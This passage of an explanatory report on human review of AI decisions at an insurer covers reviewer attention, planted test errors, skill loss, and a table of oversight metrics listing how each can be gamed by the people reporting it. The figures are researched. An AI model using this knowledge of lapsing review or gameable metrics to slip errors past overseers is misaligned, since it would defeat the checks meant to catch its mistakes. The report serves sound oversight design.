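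The experiment dates from 2022 or earlier, and recruiters at work are rarely told so clearly how accurate their AI is. An organisation could keep the better AI and change the review, for example by asking people for their own answer first. The experiment does not show that it should buy a worse AI, and Dell'Acqua does not recommend that. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues likewise found, in a model described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), that a better AI can leave a firm worse off if employees respond by putting in less effort.

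Falling attention is sometimes a reason to loosen an approval rule. The rule becomes less useful because the AI makes fewer errors and people miss a larger share of them, as testers did late in their coding sessions. A limit that does not depend on attention, such as a cap on automatic payments, still works when attention falls.

If the insurer still needs human review, it can plant errors to keep reviewers alert as well as to test them. With an AI that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, planting errors in another 2 per cent of claims would cut the bonus needed for each error caught from 1,200 to about 400. The total cost of keeping reviewers alert would not fall, because the insurer would also pay the bonus for planted errors, but reviewers would see errors three times as often.

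### Keeping the skill to take over

Reviewers can also lose the ability to recognise an error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the skills oversight requires. They draw on Bainbridge (1983), who called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to intervene when it fails. Much of their evidence comes from self-reports and older kinds of automation, so it does not show how quickly a claims handler would lose her skill.

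Skill loss can distort the comparison between people and AI. Suppose handlers working alone are wrong on 15 per cent of claims when the insurer introduces the AI and on 20 per cent two years later. The AI's lead over them has grown by 5 percentage points even though the AI has not improved. Skill loss also makes loosening a restriction harder to reverse. If a bad update forces the insurer to switch the AI off, handlers will make 200 errors in 1,000 claims instead of 150.

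*The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

The insurer can give handlers practice and measure their accuracy without AI by hiding the AI's answer on a random 5 per cent of claims until the handler has decided. If the handler and the AI disagree, a second handler reviews the claim before the decision takes effect, so the test does customers little harm. At 50 such claims a month, the insurer would have 600 after a year, enough to estimate how often handlers are wrong on their own to within about 3 percentage points.

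### A report that shows both errors

Managers need only a few figures to decide whether a restriction still makes sense, but someone can improve each of them without improving the work:

| Figure | What it shows | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final decisions per 1,000 cases, including cases the AI never saw | The overall result | Count every decision that nobody challenges as right |
| The AI's error rate before correction, for each type of case | Whether the limits still fit the AI | Test it on easy cases |
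| Share of the AI's errors that people or automated checks miss | Over-reliance and missed harms | Plant obvious errors, or reject more of everything |
| Share of the AI's right answers or safe actions that they reject | Under-reliance and false blocks | Approve everything |
| Errors that each restriction adds or prevents, on balance | Over-restriction | Choose convenient assumptions about hidden outcomes |
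| Time from request to decision, including open cases | Delay | Close difficult cases early and make people reapply |

The report should show the share of errors missed next to the share of right answers rejected, with the number of cases and a confidence interval for each. It should also give the cost of the errors, or at least their severity.

Someone who does not own the restriction should draw the samples and decide which answers were right. The report should mark unmeasured figures as "unknown", since a blank can look like zero, and list restrictions that are past their review date. A manager can shorten that list by renewing restrictions without reviewing them, so each renewal should show the date of the test that supports it.
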